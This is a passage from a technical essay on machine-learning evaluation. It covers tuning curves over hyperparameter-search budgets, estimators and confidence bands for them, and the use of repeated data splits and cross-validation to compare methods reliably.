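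where $Z_i$ is a hypothetical validation error, drawn from a normal distribution centred on the one they measured. Its variance for a measured error rate $v_i$ on $N$ validation examples is $v_i(1-v_i)/(N-1)$. The weight $w_i$ is therefore the chance that configuration $i$ is really the best. To estimate the weights, they drew a hypothetical error for every configuration, noted which was lowest, and repeated this a few tens of times.

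Suppose two configurations have validation errors of 20% and 21% on about 1,000 examples, and test errors of 20% and 24%. Their weights are about 0.71 and 0.29, so the reported error is 21.2%, where the usual practice would give 20%. A third configuration with a validation error of 40% would get a weight of almost zero. In a mean over the range, it would count as much as the others, which is the main difference between the two measures. Bergstra and Bengio were estimating how well a tuned model performs when it is uncertain which configuration is best, so their score is of little use to someone who can't tune. The score also treats the validation errors as independent, although every configuration is evaluated on the same validation examples.

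McInerney (2017), in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Optimizing Machine Learning Algorithms*, argued that it is wasteful to train many models and keep only one, and proposed averaging their predictions to form a new predictor. A mean over the range averages only the models' scores. Averaging predictions with weights fixed in advance did not compete well with tuning, so McInerney combined only the top tenth of the configurations tried.

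The combined predictor's log-probability on the test data was 1.6% better than the single best configuration's for a model of topics in newsgroup posts, and 7% better for a model of face images. But the combined predictor was trained on all the data, while the single configuration was trained on less because some was set aside for validation. When both kept a separate validation set, averaging made no difference on the newsgroup posts. On the faces, ordinary tuning without a separate validation set was enough to get a 6.5% improvement, most of the 7%. McInerney's results support combining good models, especially when data are scarce, but they don't directly support scoring a method by its average configuration.

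### When users can't tune

Tuning is particularly hard in causal structure learning, where an algorithm infers from data which variables cause which and outputs a graph with arrows from causes to effects. Outside simulations, nobody knows the true graph, so users can't check which settings produce the graph closest to it.

Machlanski, Samothrakis and Clarke (2023), in *Robustness of Algorithms for Causal Structure Learning to Hyperparameter Choice*, ran eight algorithms on simulated data with every combination of settings in a grid. They counted the corrections needed to turn each predicted graph into the true one. The algorithms performed about equally well on average across all settings and simulations. But clear differences appeared when the researchers used the true graphs to choose each algorithm's ideal settings for each kind of data.

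Because the averages are equal, a user who knows nothing about the data or the settings has little reason to prefer one algorithm, but few users know that little. Machlanski and colleagues attribute the similarity to specialisation, with each algorithm suiting some kinds of data and not others. Much of the levelling may therefore come from pooling different datasets, so the result doesn't clearly show that averaging over settings alone hides the differences. The results with ideal settings show that the choice of algorithm still matters to someone with good settings, although real users have no sure way to find them.

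Machlanski and colleagues also compared the algorithms at their worst settings, which is useful to cautious users. For sparse graphs with nonlinear relationships, CAM won most often with ideal settings. LiNGAM came top with the worst settings, tied with a third algorithm on the smallest graphs. For sparse graphs with linear relationships, FGES came top with both ideal and worst settings, though sometimes in a tie.

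Most users will do much better than the worst case. For each algorithm, Machlanski and colleagues found the configuration with the best average result across the simulations. On small sparse graphs, these fixed settings came fairly close to the ideal ones, as did the defaults that the algorithms' authors recommend. A user who can't tune can adopt such settings and choose an algorithm to suit the data. For that user, an algorithm's score at its recommended settings is more informative than its best score or its mean over the whole grid.

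## The case for reporting a curve over tuning budgets

Most users will try more than one configuration, perhaps five or twenty, but can't try as many as the researchers did. A tuning curve gives the score they can expect at each budget, and Card and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the whole curve. This requires no extra training, because researchers can estimate the curve from the trials of one ordinary random search.

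### From the mean to the maximum

Suppose a researcher draws configurations independently from the search distribution, trains each one once and records its validation score. Let $F(v)$ be the probability that one such score is at most $v$, and let $V_n^*$ be the best of $n$ scores. The best is at most $v$ only if all $n$ scores are, and the draws are independent, so

$$P(V_n^*\le v)=F(v)^n.$$

A single random configuration beats the 90th-percentile score for the range 10% of the time. The best of ten beats it 65% of the time, and the best of fifty beats it 99.5% of the time.

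The tuning curve is the average of $V_n^*$, with each possible score weighted by its probability of being the best:

$$\theta_n=\mathbb{E}[V_n^*]=\sum_v v\,\big[F(v)^n-F(v^-)^n\big],$$

where $F(v^-)$ is the probability of a score strictly below $v$. At $n=1$ the bracket is just the probability of scoring $v$, so $\theta_1$ is the mean over the range. As $n$ grows, $F(v)^n$ shrinks towards zero for every score below the highest one attainable, so $\theta_n$ climbs towards that highest score. The mean and the best are therefore the two ends of one curve, and the best score from a 50-trial search is a single noisy observation of $\theta_{50}$.

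### Two estimates from the same five trials

Researchers don't know $F$, so they have to estimate the curve from the $m$ trials they ran. Card and colleagues replace $F(v)$ with the fraction of observed scores at or below $v$. With the scores sorted from lowest, $v_{(1)}$, to highest, $v_{(m)}$, this "plug-in" estimate is

$$\hat V_n=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{j^n-(j-1)^n}{m^n}\,v_{(j)}.$$

It is the expected best of $n$ draws from the list of observed scores when the same score can come up more than once. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proposed drawing without repeats instead:

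$$\hat U_n=\sum_{j=n}^{m}\frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{m}{n}}\,v_{(j)}.$$

The denominator counts all the sets of $n$ trials, and the numerator counts those in which $v_{(j)}$ is the highest score.

Methods A and B from the earlier made-up example scored 60, 70, 75, 78, 90 and 80, 81, 82, 83, 84. Those five configurations were the whole range. Now suppose that each list comes from five random trials in a much larger range. The two estimates of the tuning curves are:

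| Tuning budget | A, no repeats | B, no repeats | A, plug-in | B, plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6 | 82.0 | 74.6 | 82.0 |
| 2 | 81.4 | 83.0 | 80.0 | 82.8 |
| 3 | 84.9 | 83.5 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| 4 | 87.6 | 83.8 | 84.6 | 83.4 |
| 5 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 83.6 |

For a budget of three, there are ten ways to pick three of A's trials without repeats. The highest score is 90 in six of them, 78 in three and 75 in one, so the estimate is $(6\times 90+3\times 78+75)/10=84.9$. With repeats, only 61 of the 125 equally likely sequences of three draws include the 90, which lowers the estimate to 82.8.

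Both estimates favour B at a budget of one or two trials and A at four or five, but they disagree at three. A's whole advantage comes from one lucky or well-chosen configuration. If the fifth trial had scored 79 instead of 90, A would not have caught up with B at any budget, so five trials are far too few to locate the budget at which A overtakes B.

### How the budget changes the winner

In Card and colleagues' film-review comparison, logistic regression has the higher expected validation accuracy until about ten trials, where the curves cross and the convolutional network moves ahead. The network needs about 16 trials to reach an expected best accuracy of 39.5%. After all 50 trials, its best accuracy was 40.5%, only 0.7 points above logistic regression's 39.8%.

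Measuring the budget in trials also favors the network because it ignores training time. One network took 39 seconds to train on a graphics processor, while one logistic regression took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor. A user could try about 250 logistic regressions in the time it takes to train ten networks.

Card and colleagues therefore used training time as the budget when they next compared three ways of representing words in a sentiment classifier. The simplest was GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. The other two used ELMo, a language model that represents each word in its context, and either left ELMo unchanged ("frozen") or trained it further on the task ("fine-tuned"). With 50 configurations of each, GloVe was the best choice for budgets under two hours, frozen ELMo for budgets between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuned ELMo for longer ones. An earlier paper had recommended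 freezing ELMo rather than fine-tuning it, but that advice fails for someone with ten days of computing time.

Readers can also use a curve to estimate how much tuning it would take to match a published score. In the published results for SciTail, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another, a new model called DGEM beat three others. Card and colleagues estimated that random search would need about 20 trials to match DGEM's published accuracy but only two to match that of the simplest baseline. With larger budgets, all four models did substantially better than their published scores, and the best model depended on the budget, although the three neural networks were close. For BiDAF, a question-answering model, matching the published score took 55 trials, or 18 days on one graphics processor.

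These estimates don't show how much tuning the original researchers did. Card and colleagues had to guess reasonable ranges, and they suspect that the original researchers tuned by hand. An experienced person may find a good configuration in far fewer than 55 trials. But a newcomer applying BiDAF to another dataset may not have that experience, and the published score doesn't show how much tuning they will need. Of 50 papers that Card and colleagues sampled from a 2018 language-processing conference, only 10% reported the number of trials and only 8% reported the bounds of the search.

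Even without a full curve, readers can use the number of trials to judge which comparisons to trust. If a lightly tuned method beats a heavily tuned one, tuning the winner more won't reverse the result. If the heavily tuned method wins, the cause could be the method or the tuning. Card and colleagues give the example of a recurrent language model that other researchers had tuned for 1,500 rounds. A new model that beats it with a smaller tuning budget is probably better, but one that loses may just need more tuning.

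### Bias, variance and wrong conclusions

Tang and colleagues proved that the plug-in estimate is too low on average at every budget above one. The estimate allows repeats, so some draws duplicate earlier trials and the highest scores get too little weight. Drawing without repeats removes the bias. Three draws from A's list then include the 90 with probability 0.60, compared with 0.49 when repeats are allowed.

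To find out whether the bias matters, they tuned a simple neural network and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to classify documents. They then fitted smooth distributions to the scores and simulated new searches from them, so they knew the true curves. The LSTM was harder to tune but better after enough trials. In searches of 25 trials per model, the plug-in estimate on average ranked the simple network above the LSTM at budgets of 20 to 25 trials, even though the LSTM was better at those budgets.

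Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), several of whom had written the 2019 paper, replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* that an unbiased estimate can still be a bad one if it varies too much. They simulated searches of 30 trials with scores normally distributed around 60%, and compared the unbiased and plug-in estimates with a third, which had the largest bias and the lowest variance. The unbiased estimate had the highest variance, and the plug-in estimate had the lowest mean squared error, which counts both bias and variance.

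They also ran 100 real trials each of a convolutional network and a linear classifier on the film reviews. The network performed better at every budget. To simulate a smaller search, they repeatedly drew between 15 and 30 of those trials per model and compared the models at the full budget. The unbiased estimate favored the wrong model more often than either of the other two estimates, and they recommend the plug-in estimate.

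That test puts the unbiased estimate at a disadvantage. When the budget equals the number of trials, only one set can be drawn, so the unbiased estimate is the highest score observed, as with A's 90.0 in the table. The estimate that lost was therefore equivalent to the ordinary practice of comparing best scores. The downward bias of the other estimates also did little harm, because the network led at every budget. Where the curves cross, as they did for Tang and colleagues, an estimate that is too low for a late-improving method can make the wrong method look best.

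The choice between the estimates matters much less when researchers run many more trials than the budgets of interest. With all 100 trials, the three estimated curves in the film-review comparison looked nearly the same.

### Confidence bands for the whole curve

A bigger problem is that a different random search could have produced a different curve, and a researcher who ran only one search would not see this. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) took samples of 25 trials per model from the document-classification results. In one sample, the LSTM overtook the simple network after 20 trials by the plug-in estimate and after 13 by the unbiased one. In another, it never did by either estimate.

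Researchers often measure such uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed scores and measures how much the estimate varies, but it works badly here. Tang and colleagues simulated searches of 50 trials and built intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. By a budget of 20 trials, only about 70% of them did. Resampling never produces a score above the best one observed, but the expected best of many trials depends on how likely such scores are.

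Lourie and colleagues instead put bounds on $F$ and convert them into bounds on the curve:

1. They sort the $m$ scores. If scores vary continuously, the true percentile of the $j$-th lowest, $F(v_{(j)})$, follows a known distribution, $\mathrm{Beta}(j,\,m+1-j)$, whatever the shape of $F$. With 48 trials, for instance, the best observed score is on average at the 98th percentile of the range, but it could easily be lower.
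2. They choose an interval for each of these percentiles, wide enough that all the intervals hold at once with a chosen probability, such as 80%. Since $F$ never decreases, the intervals also limit its value between the observed scores.
3. They raise the lower and upper bounds on $F$ to the power $n$, which gives bounds on the distribution of the best of $n$ trials.
4. They read off the median of that distribution at each budget.

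Lourie and colleagues prefer the median because it is easy to interpret, as half of all searches with that budget do better and half do worse. The mean also has no useful upper confidence band unless the score has a maximum, since a tiny chance of an enormous score could make the mean arbitrarily large. The median best of $n$ trials is the score $v$ at which $F(v)^n=0.5$, so it is the $0.5^{1/n}$ quantile of scores over the range. That is the 50th percentile for one trial, the 87th for five, the 93rd for ten and nearly the 99th for fifty. A median curve therefore starts at the median score over the range, not the mean.

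These percentiles also explain why the bands need so much data. To estimate performance at a budget of fifty, a researcher has to know where the top 1.4% of configurations score, and a search of fifty trials may not contain any of them. Lourie and colleagues found that bounding the first $n$ budgets with 80% confidence takes about $6.25n$ trials. A search of 48 trials covers budgets up to about eight, and reaching fifty would take more than 300 trials. Beyond the largest budget covered, the upper band jumps to the highest possible score, such as 100% accuracy.

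They tried the bands on two language models, DeBERTa and its successor DeBERTaV3, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They tuned five hyperparameters, running 48 trials of each model. They tentatively call the evidence weak if one model's band excludes the other's estimated curve, fair if each band excludes the other's curve, and strong if the bands don't overlap over a substantial part of the curve. By this rule they found strong evidence that DeBERTaV3 is better at all budgets, although with 48 trials the bands can only support this for budgets of up to about eight trials.

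To check the method, they ran 1,024 trials of each model, fitted distributions to the scores and simulated new searches. The bands contained the true median curve as often as they should at every confidence level.

The same curves can show whether a hyperparameter is worth tuning. Lourie and colleagues compared tuning the number of passes through the training data, between one and four, with keeping the default of three. After adjusting for the extra time that longer runs take, they found weak evidence that keeping the default was better.

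### Extrapolating beyond the trials

A user who has run $n$ trials may want to know whether to run another. *Random Search Hyper-Parameter Tuning* (2022) estimates the expected gain from trial $n+1$ given the scores so far. Estimating the gain from many more trials requires an assumption about how $F$ behaves near the best configuration, where a search has few or no observations.

Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, derive such a shape from a geometric argument. They work with the loss, where lower is better. Near the lowest point of a smooth surface, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from that point. Configurations whose loss is within $\delta$ of the minimum therefore lie within a distance proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$ in each direction that affects the loss. If $\gamma$ directions matter, these configurations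 fill a volume proportional to $\delta^{\gamma/2}$, and a random draw lands among them with a probability proportional to that volume. Leaving out the noise from seeds, the probability that a configuration has a loss $Y$ of at most $y$ is

$$P(Y\le y)=\left(\frac{y-\alpha}{\beta-\alpha}\right)^{\gamma/2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the lowest loss attainable in the range, $\beta$ controls how tightly losses cluster near it, and $\gamma$ is the effective number of hyperparameters. Lourie and colleagues then add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to account for variation across random seeds. After fitting these four parameters to the best results from a random search, they can calculate the tuning curve at any budget.

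The effective number of hyperparameters, $\gamma$, determines how quickly tuning lowers the loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) give the gap between the expected best loss after $n$ trials and $\alpha$ as roughly proportional to $n^{-2/\gamma}$. Doubling the number of trials cuts the gap to a quarter if $\gamma=1$ and to a half if $\gamma=2$, but only to about 71% if $\gamma=4$.

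The 2025 paper tests the theory on a small language model with 33 million parameters, on DeBERTaV3 and on ResNet18, an image classifier, with 1,024 trials of each. The predicted shape fitted the best 44% of configurations for the small language model, 57% for DeBERTaV3 and 34% for ResNet18. Because these shares are large, the theory described almost the whole tuning curve, from the first or second trial onwards. Both versions of DeBERTa had five nominal hyperparameters but only one effective hyperparameter, and three image classifiers had seven nominal hyperparameters but only two effective ones.

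Lourie and colleagues checked the noise assumption by choosing eight ResNet18 configurations of varying quality and training each one 128 times. The scores were close to normally distributed for all but the worst. The spread was larger for bad configurations, but as quality improved it settled to a constant, as the theory requires, well before the region where they apply the theory.

They then tried to extrapolate from only 48 trials per task. The earlier bands became useless after a budget of eight, while the new ones stayed informative beyond 48 and contained the true curve wherever the earlier ones did. This is encouraging, but they showed only one sample of 48 for each of three tasks, too few to establish how often the extrapolation fails. They also chose by eye where the predicted shape begins to hold. If the best configuration lies outside the range, the fitted $\alpha$ provides no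 information about it.

Lourie and colleagues applied the theory to language models of different sizes in 2026. The share of random configurations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best attainable loss rose from 7.9% with 4 million parameters to 28.1% with 134 million. A 95% chance of finding at least one such configuration would require 37 trials for the small model and 10 for the larger one. The effective number of hyperparameters fell to one as the models grew. A tuning curve measured on a small model may therefore overstate how much tuning a larger version needs.

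The predicted shape also helps check the search, since its absence suggests that the search never got close to the best configuration. The 2026 paper compares two versions of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. One normalises the signal before each processing step, and the other normalises it after. The shape appeared readily in the first version. In the second it appeared only among the very best configurations, even though the researchers ran about four times as many trials for it at the two smaller sizes. They took this as an early sign that the second version is harder to tune.

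### Where the curve does not apply

All of these formulas assume independent draws from a fixed distribution. The many researchers who tune by hand use earlier results to choose the next configuration, as does Bayesian optimisation, so $F(v)^n$ doesn't describe the best of $n$ trials in either case.

Researchers can still plot the progress of an adaptive search, as in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, which combines random search with an adaptive method. In its continuous-control tasks, most of the improvement came within 25 to 50 trials, while the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. But such a plot shows only particular searches, and the confidence bands don't apply to it.

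Lourie and colleagues (2023) suggest using random search to compare methods and any better technique to tune the method that goes into use. They also note that Hyperband, which saves time by stopping poor runs early, can keep its trials independent if researchers fix the stopping thresholds in advance. A curve based on random search, however, describes a search that many users won't run. A skilled user will probably do better than the curve at the same budget, and that skill may help more with a familiar method than with a new one. Random search also works poorly when the effective number of hyperparameters is high.

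Tuning curves usually plot validation scores, which selection bias inflates. Such an estimated curve can never fall as the budget grows, even if performance on new data does. *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, in experiments on tabular data, the average score peaked between 500 and 750 random configurations and was slightly lower at 4,000 because the larger searches overfitted the validation data.

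The curve also depends on the search distribution as much as the mean does. As Franceschi and colleagues explain, the number of trials needed to find a good configuration depends only on the probability $p$ that a single draw is good. For a 95% chance of success it is

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

If 10% of the range is good, a user needs 29 random trials for a 95% chance of finding a good setting. If a researcher widens the range with useless settings until only 5% of it is good, the user needs 59. The method and its best configuration haven't changed, but the method now looks twice as hard to tune. Giving two methods equal budgets doesn't solve this problem. Card and colleagues note that researchers may already have narrowed the range for a familiar method through years of experience, and those earlier trials don't appear on its curve.

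## The case for spending runs on repeated data splits

If every configuration shares one test set and its examples happen to be easy, the mean, the best score and the tuning curve will be too high. Repeating the experiment on new splits of the data reduces this error, but each repetition takes a training run that could have gone to another configuration.

The error is largest when data are scarce. For a method with 80% accuracy and a test set of 200 examples, the random choice of test examples gives the score a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) reports that more than half of the most popular fifth of datasets on OpenML, a public repository, have fewer than 1,000 examples. It also cites an analysis of 10,963 healthcare studies that used machine learning, fewer than 14% of which reported using cross-validation.

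### Three ways to resample

Researchers with one dataset can't draw new training sets from the source of the data, so they imitate this by resampling the examples they have. With 1,000 examples, the three common schemes work as follows:

- Repeated holdout picks 200 examples at random for testing, trains on the other 800, and repeats this with a new random choice each time.
- K-fold cross-validation divides the data into k equal parts, called folds, and tests on each fold in turn after training on the rest. With five folds, each training set has 800 examples and each example appears in exactly one test set.
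- Out-of-bootstrap testing draws 1,000 training examples at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some examples come up several times. About 368 never come up, and these form the test set.

In each case, the estimate is the average over the $J$ splits:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}(\lambda)=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\hat R_{T_j}\big(\hat f_{\lambda,D_j,\xi_j}\big).$$

Here $D_j$ and $T_j$ are the training and test parts of split $j$, $\xi_j$ is a new seed, and $\hat R_{T_j}$ is the average loss on the test part. Since the training set changes each time, this estimates the learner's expected generalisation error on the kind of training set the scheme produces, rather than the error of one model. Five-fold cross-validation trains on 800 of the 1,000 examples, so it usually slightly overstates the error of a model trained on all of them. The bootstrap is likely to overstate it more,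 because its training sets contain only about 632 different examples.

The schemes also differ in precision. With five random holdouts of 200, an example has a 33% chance of never appearing in a test set, while others appear two or three times. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, show why this matters. Each example affects the estimate in two ways, by testing models and by helping to train them. Let $v_i$ be example $i$'s share of all the testing and $w_i$ its share of all the training. Leaving out smaller terms for the joint effects of several examples, the variance of the estimate is

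$$\sigma_V^2\sum_i v_i^2+\sigma_T^2\sum_i w_i^2+2\gamma\sum_i v_iw_i,$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ measures how much examples differ in difficulty, $\sigma_T^2$ how much they differ in their effect on the trained model, and $\gamma$ how far the two go together. The shares add up to one, so the sums of squares are smallest when all the shares are equal. K-fold cross-validation guarantees equal shares, while the other two schemes leave them to chance.

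The gap in variance between repeated holdout and k-fold cross-validation shrinks as the number of holdout splits grows. By a large-sample formula from Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, the variance from a single 20% holdout is 5 times that of k-fold cross-validation. The ratio falls to 1.8 with five random holdouts and 1.2 with 20. A practical advantage of repeated holdout is that researchers can stop after any number of splits, whereas increasing the number of folds in k-fold cross-validation also changes the size of the training sets.

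### How to allocate 100 runs

Suppose a researcher can afford 100 runs and wants to estimate a method's mean over a range. Scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across configurations and 2 points across splits. A residual of 1 point covers seeds and everything else. These numbers are made up, and real methods differ widely in how much their untuned configurations vary. If the three effects are independent, and the researcher spreads $M$ runs evenly over $m$ configurations and $J$ splits, the variance of the average score is

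$$\frac{3^2}{m}+\frac{2^2}{J}+\frac{1^2}{M}.$$

| Use of the 100 runs | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 configurations, all on one split | 0.09 + 4 + 0.01 | 2.02 |
| 10 configurations, each on the same 10 splits | 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.01 | 1.14 |
| 100 configurations, each on its own split | 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 | 0.37 |
| 1 configuration on 100 splits | 9 + 0.04 + 0.01 | 3.01 |

With a single split, nearly all the error comes from that split. Even a million configurations would leave a standard error of 2. Giving each configuration a new split reduces the error to less than a fifth of its single-split value and needs no extra training.

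Running one configuration on 100 splits gives the worst estimate of the mean over the range, because the result depends heavily on which configuration the researcher drew. But it estimates that configuration's own score well, with a standard error of only 0.22. That score is more useful than the mean to someone who has already tuned the method and wants to know how well the chosen configuration works.

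### Comparing two methods on the same splits

Researchers usually care about the difference in performance between two methods. If they train and test both on the same splits, an easy test set raises both scores, so part of the split noise cancels in the difference.

In the same example, suppose the split effects for methods A and B have a correlation of 0.5 and the researcher runs 100 configurations of each. The difference between their means has a standard error of 0.53 if every run has its own split, and 0.49 if the methods share 100 splits. The gain is small because most of the remaining error comes from the configurations. If the researcher has already tuned both methods and fixed one configuration for each, sharing the splits lowers the standard error from 0.32 to 0.24.

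This cancellation is also the best argument for the fixed test sets that most benchmarks use. If a split affected both methods identically, its noise would cancel, and one shared split would be as good as 100. With a correlation of 0.5, however, a single shared split leaves a standard error of 2.05. Bouthillier and colleagues point out that the comparison is supposed to hold for the wider population the test examples came from, even though testing every method on the same examples seems fair.

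Hothorn, Leisch and colleagues (2005), in *The Design and Analysis of Benchmark Experiments*, built a general framework around shared splits. They treat a method's score as a random variable that depends on the training set. A researcher draws $B$ training sets, runs every method on each of them, and records the difference $d_b$ between two methods on training set $b$. The researcher can then apply standard statistical tests to the differences, for instance with the statistic

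$$t=\sqrt{B}\,\frac{\bar d}{s_d},$$

where $\bar d$ is their mean and $s_d$ their standard deviation. Tuning counts as part of fitting in this framework, so a method has to choose its hyperparameters again on each training set.

A simulation compared a straight-line regression with one that adds a squared term. When the true relationship was straight, the simpler regression predicted better, so a significance test at the 5% level should rarely have favored the one with the squared term. With 150 training examples and a fixed test set of 150, it did so 7.2% of the time, because some test sets happened to suit that regression. With out-of-bootstrap testing, it did so 5.4% of the time.

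When the true relationship was slightly curved, testing on the fixed test set showed the advantage of the squared term in 83% of simulated experiments. Pooling all 300 examples and resampling them raised this to 97%. Some of the improvement may come from larger training sets, since each contained 300 draws from the pooled data instead of 150. But a researcher with 300 examples does face this choice, and resampling made better use of them.

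### How much data splits matter in deep learning

Deep learning researchers often retrain a network with several seeds but keep the split fixed. To find out whether this captures the most important variation, Bouthillier and colleagues studied five tasks:

- classifying small photographs from the CIFAR10 collection with a convolutional network
- marking which pixels of a photograph belong to which object
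- judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, with the language model BERT
- judging whether one sentence follows from another (a task called RTE), also with BERT
- predicting which protein fragments bind to a molecule of the immune system, with a small neural network

They fixed the hyperparameters at reasonable values and varied one source of chance at a time, running each 200 times. Resampling the data by the bootstrap produced the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training examples. Repeating the hyperparameter search, with everything else fixed, produced about as much variance on average as changing the initial weights. These effects weren't independent, so their variances can't simply be added as in the 100-run example.

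Most of the variance from resampling seems to come from the limited size of the test set. If a model is right with probability $p$ on each of $n'$ test examples, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n'}$. That is about 2.8 points for RTE, with 277 test examples and 66% accuracy, and 0.3 points for CIFAR10, with 10,000 test examples and 91% accuracy. Bouthillier and colleagues observed a spread close to these values. Resplitting therefore matters much more on small benchmarks. Even on CIFAR10, though, the total variation was about as large as the typical gap between successive published records.

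Eve and colleagues explain why extra seeds can't replace extra data splits. Part of the error in a test score comes from which examples are in the test set, and every model trained on that split shares it. Another part comes from which of those examples a particular model gets wrong. Averaging over seeds reduces only the part that differs between models. Rerunning a deterministic learner on the same split gives the same score, so averaging its runs doesn't reduce the error.

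### Tuning on every split or only once

Resampling becomes expensive when it includes tuning. Bouthillier and colleagues compare two procedures. Their "ideal" estimator repeats everything $k$ times:

1. Draw a new split and new seeds.
2. Run a complete hyperparameter search on the training and validation data.
3. Train a model with the chosen configuration and score it on the test data.

The faster estimator runs the search once and then repeats only the training and testing, with a new split and new seeds each time. For $k$ repetitions and $T$ trials per search, the ideal estimator needs about $kT$ trainings and the faster one about $k+T$. With 100 repetitions and 200 trials per search, the totals are about 20,000 and 300. In their experiments, the ideal estimator took 1,070 hours for 100 repetitions and the faster one took 21.

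The ideal estimator's variance is $\sigma^2/k$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single score. The cheaper estimator reuses one configuration, so its scores all depend on the outcome of the same search and are correlated. If $V$ is the variance of one of its scores and $\rho$ the average correlation between two of them, the variance of their mean is

$$\frac{V}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V.$$

The first term shrinks as $k$ grows, but the second approaches $\rho V$. With $\rho=0.1$, 100 runs give about as much precision as nine independent ones, and no number of runs gives more than ten independent ones would. With $\rho=0.5$, the limit is two.

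This formula implies that randomising the split or the seeds makes the average score more precise, even though the individual scores vary more from run to run. Bouthillier and colleagues call this result counter-intuitive. It holds because fixing the split or the seeds makes all the scores wrong in the same direction, so averaging them helps less. Researchers should therefore randomise as much as they can, even if they lack the compute to repeat the search.

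The experiments support this. When only the initial weights varied, 100 runs that shared one hyperparameter search were at best about as precise as two ideal runs. When only the split varied, they were worth between two and ten ideal runs, depending on the task. When everything except the search varied, they were worth between two and 100. On some tasks, the estimator that tuned only once was nearly as good as the ideal one with a fiftieth of the compute, while on others most of its runs added little precision.

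The estimator that needs less compute still includes a full search, so the study supports resampling after tuning. It doesn't show that researchers can skip tuning or should average over untuned configurations. The estimator is also biased, because a configuration that suits the first split may not suit the others. Since the later splits reshuffle the whole dataset, their test sets can include examples that the search used to choose the configuration. Nested cross-validation, which tunes again inside each training set, avoids this but takes about as much compute as the ideal estimator.

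### Deciding which method is better

With scores from many splits, a researcher still needs a rule for declaring a winner. Bouthillier and colleagues simulated three rules, using the variances they had measured on the five tasks:

| Rule for preferring A to B | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| A's score in a single run is higher by at least a typical published improvement | about 10% | about 75% |
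| A's average over 50 runs is higher by at least the same amount | under 5% | about 90% |
| A beats B often enough over 50 paired runs | about 5% | about 30% |

A false positive means preferring method A when the two methods are equally good, and a false negative means missing a real and meaningful advantage. Under the recommended rule, a researcher computes the share of paired runs that A wins and its confidence interval. A counts as better if the lower end of the interval is above 50%, so that the result is unlikely to be noise, and the upper end is above 75%, so that the advantage could be large enough to matter. The rule worked reasonably well even with the estimator that needs less compute, though it worked better with the ideal one.

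The comparison is somewhat unfair to averages. The second rule misses so many real improvements mainly because its threshold, about two standard deviations of a single score, is high and doesn't fall as the number of runs increases. Bouthillier and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary t-test on the averages would adjust the threshold for the number of runs. The 75% cutoff is a convention that happened to work on their five tasks.

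Counting wins can also favor a different method than averaging scores does. Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,000 Yelp reviews to predict the star rating. XLM-RoBERTa beat BERT in roughly 70% to 85% of single-split comparisons, but its training occasionally failed badly, which left its mean slightly lower. Someone who can detect and restart failed runs should prefer XLM-RoBERTa; otherwise, BERT has the better average. With a single split, BERT ranked first only 24% of the time. Averaging over 20 splits raised this to 56%, still not much better than chance.

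### What overlapping data does to the error bars

The 100-run example assumed independent splits. In practice, the splits all come from one dataset, so their training sets overlap and the same examples appear in several test sets. If the dataset is unusual, that affects every split. Even the ideal estimator only approaches the average score over resamples of that dataset, which may differ from the score on new data.

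Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a simple correction. Suppose the scores from any two splits have a correlation of $\rho$, and each score has a variance of $\sigma^2$. The sample variance of the $J$ scores, $s^2$, is then too small, with an expected value of $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. The variance of their mean is $\sigma^2\big(\rho+(1-\rho)/J\big)$. Dividing one by the other shows that the variance of the mean is

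$$\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)\mathbb{E}[s^2].$$

The correlation is unknown, so Nadeau and Bengio approximate it by assuming that the loss on a test example depends on the example and the size of the training set, but not on which examples are in the training set. Under this assumption, $\rho$ is the fraction of the data in the test set, and $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is the ratio of test to training examples, $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$. For 100 splits with 20% test sets, the usual formula multiplies $s^2$ by 0.01 and the corrected one multiplies it by 0.26, so the corrected standard error is about five times as large.

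In their simulations, they repeatedly drew 300 of 20,000 letter-recognition examples and compared two simple classifiers. The uncorrected test was supposed to give false positives 10% of the time but gave them far more often. The corrected test was usually about right or slightly cautious. Using more than 15 splits hardly improved its ability to detect real differences, which is expected because the $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$ term in the formula doesn't shrink as the number of splits $J$ grows.

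Under the same approximation, with 20% test sets, a fifth of the split variance in the 100-run example, or 0.8, would be common to all the splits and would not average out. The standard error for 100 fresh pairs would be about 0.97 instead of 0.37, which is still less than half the 2.02 from using one split.

The approximation may be too pessimistic, however. It implies that repeated splitting with 20% test sets can never be worth more than a test set five times as large. Eve and colleagues used simulated data to measure how much larger a test set the repeated splits were worth. After 200 splits, the answer was about 5 times for ridge regression, a stable linear method, but 10 times for a small neural network and 15 times for a method based on random features. On lymph node scans and the Yelp reviews, it reached about 11 times after only 20 splits. These figures reflect only the noise from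 limited test data, not differences in quality between the trained models.

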